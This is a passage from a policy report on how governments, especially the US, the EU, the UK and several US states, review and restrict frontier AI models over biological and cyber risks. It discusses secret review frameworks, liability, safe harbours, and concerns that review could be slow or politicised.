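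A similar dispute about biology would be harder to resolve. Anthropic could ask eight other models for the same exploit and test whether each model's version worked, but nobody could safely compare instructions for making a pathogen that way. Officials would have less evidence, and a wrong decision could do far more harm, either by allowing a deadly attack or by stopping medical research for no reason.

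SecureBio therefore wants the government to build a system for these decisions before it needs one. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, similarly argues for agreeing in advance on clear triggers for action. A trigger might be an independent finding that a model helps novices make a known pathogen, and it could come with a list of the people officials must consult before restricting the model.

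### A voluntary system in name

After June, any developer that refused a government review had to consider what had happened to Anthropic. By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI first gave the model to selected organisations, then released it more widely on 9 July. Later in July, Google said it had shown the government a cybersecurity model before release.

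*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process with no published criteria or fixed timetable. De Mooy sees no basis for it in law, only government pressure and companies' probable judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Because none of this appears in the order, a lawyer could correctly tell a developer that it is free to release a model tomorrow, and the developer might still decide to wait.

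A White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the AI framework by their 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials previewed it for companies on 4 August but declined to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public still didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

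The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October. He wrote that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. At least one foreign government has kept its access, since the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November.

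Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that open-weight models were exempt in August, though officials told companies they might include these models. The exemption makes little sense if the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, because the government could not suspend an open-weight model as it suspended Fable 5.

In late September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a separate accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, based on independent audits and internal controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year. By 31 January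 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance. These measures could give outsiders better information, but they don't give the government the legal power to stop a release.

### Other routes for biology

US officials can examine biological risks outside the executive order. In 2025 the Commerce Department made CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, responsible for evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Steph Guerra said on a RAND podcast that at NIST she had built up the government's capacity to test models for national security risks. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

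CAISI can therefore test for biological dangers, but no rule prescribes what happens after an alarming result. The NSA decides which models are covered based only on their cyber abilities. Anthropic has voluntarily offered the government early access to models that advance any capability important to national security, which could include biology.

Under the September accord, the companies will also plan controls for "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity", according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The stated purpose is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls address models acting on their own and would do little about a person who asks a model for help with a biological virus.

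The US government has done more outside AI policy. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August that the administration was reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments responsible for it. The administration's most concrete step so far is its November policy on screening synthetic DNA.

### Europe, Britain and the American states

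The European Union has the broadest legal powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which lists biological weapons among the risks they must assess.

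From August 2026, the EU AI Act authorises the European Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission has to act quickly to prevent harm.

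The UK has concentrated on technical expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests models for biological, chemical and hacking risks, and has often worked with developers before release. But it depends on their cooperation and can't order a company to hand over a model or delay its release.

The UK has also begun to pay for defences. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will initially prioritise detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes it as part of a £165 million national initiative.

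OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the Lab up to £100 million more. OpenAI will provide computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, while Anthropic will provide model credits, access and technical support. This help could be valuable for analysing outbreak data or designing vaccines, but the Lab can't use model credits to pay for a clinical trial or a factory. The £100 million in public money is therefore a better guide to how much physical work the Lab can do.

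The Lab could still fill a gap. If its access includes unreleased models, its scientists could be among the first defenders to learn of a dangerous ability and start work before the public release. That would bring it closer to a biological Glasswing than any US programme described so far. But it would depend on companies whose models contribute to the danger, so it would need enough public money to continue if one of them withdrew.

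California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The catastrophic risks it covers include expert-level help with biological weapons. California can fine a developer for breaking these rules but cannot make it wait for approval before releasing a model.

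Virginia is at an earlier stage. SecureBio reports that in 2026 legislators there told a state commission to study *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that would check models against safety benchmarks. Developers would volunteer for the checks and earn a seal of approval if they passed.

| Measure | Does it cover biology? | Can it delay a release? | Does it fund defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
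| US executive order | No | Not legally, though developers have waited | For software, from existing budgets |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | They could | They can force a withdrawal | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but need not approve it first | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No, its main work is testing |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Yes | No | Yes |
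| California's law | Yes | No | No |
| Virginia's proposed system | It would depend on the benchmarks | No | No |

Congress may add to the list in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, but that the direction of their AI policy is still unclear. The FRONTIER Act, a bill under revision, would expand reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

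### Safe harbours and liability

SecureBio wants the US government to buy or use only models that independent experts have tested for dangerous biological abilities. Most leading American developers want federal customers, so this requirement could influence them without the government having to license every model. It would have much less effect on a foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

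The testers would use standard tests and settings so that scores for different models could be compared. SecureBio would combine this testing with its proposed national standard for verified access.

In return, developers would get a *safe harbour*, legal protection for a company that meets certain conditions. A developer that submitted its model for testing and dealt with the risks the testers found would face less liability if the model later contributed to harm. Without this protection, a company's lawyers might prefer that it didn't run the tests, because the results could become evidence against it in court.

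The protection is only as good as the tests, however. In the earlier hypothetical example, a safe harbour would protect the developers of all 20 dangerous models that passed the test. The conditions would also need to cover safeguards and monitoring after release, and exclude developers that ignored later signs of danger.

The alternative is to make developers pay more of the cost of any harm. The Leadership Now Project's plan includes liability rules for AI, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix on liability for biological risks. In principle, a company that expected to compensate the victims of an attack would consider the victims' losses when deciding whether to release a model. It could then choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, without waiting for an official to approve each safeguard.

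This works better for harms that a company can afford to pay for. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion pandemic and a $1 billion delay, a developer that counted the full damage would hold the model back if the chance of causing the pandemic were above about 0.01%. If the developer had only $1 trillion to lose before going bankrupt, its own losses would justify a delay only above about 0.1%. The threshold would be higher still for a smaller company.

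Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference. An attacker might have consulted several models, read published papers and asked a colleague, and investigators might never recover the conversations. Compulsory insurance could help with the problem of companies that can't pay, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier model. It wouldn't help victims prove their case, and insurers would struggle as much as everyone else to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

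Liability therefore works better for a hacked hospital than for a pandemic. Courts can often trace a software attack and put a price on the damage, while compensation after a pandemic would come too late for many victims. A law can combine the two approaches by protecting developers from ordinary lawsuits unless they hid a dangerous result.

### Fears of slow or political review

People who oppose a government veto have good evidence from 2026. The Fable 5 suspension interrupted work for customers around the world, including defenders who were using the models to find and fix flaws. Three months earlier, in March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in litigation. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the export controls, but the government published no criteria, so outsiders had little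 way to check.

Secret rules can also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the framework published. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't design a model to meet them. It also has fewer staff to negotiate with the government and less money to survive a long delay.

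Government requirements also face constitutional objections. Courts have not settled whether publishing model weights counts as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections however courts decide that question.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and asks for published thresholds, time limits on reviews, clear outcomes and accountability. She compares this with export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules, so companies knew whether their products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. For biology, officials could similarly announce that a model needs review if it gives novices substantial help with a known pathogen, and keep the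 test questions and the most worrying topics secret.

Rules of this kind also need to specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. If the developer may then release the model, a short-staffed agency could let a dangerous one through, but if the developer must keep waiting, officials could block a model by doing nothing. The rule could depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer could release a hosted model with strong biology filters once the deadline passes, because it could still restrict the model later, but it would have to wait for a decision before publishing a model's weights.
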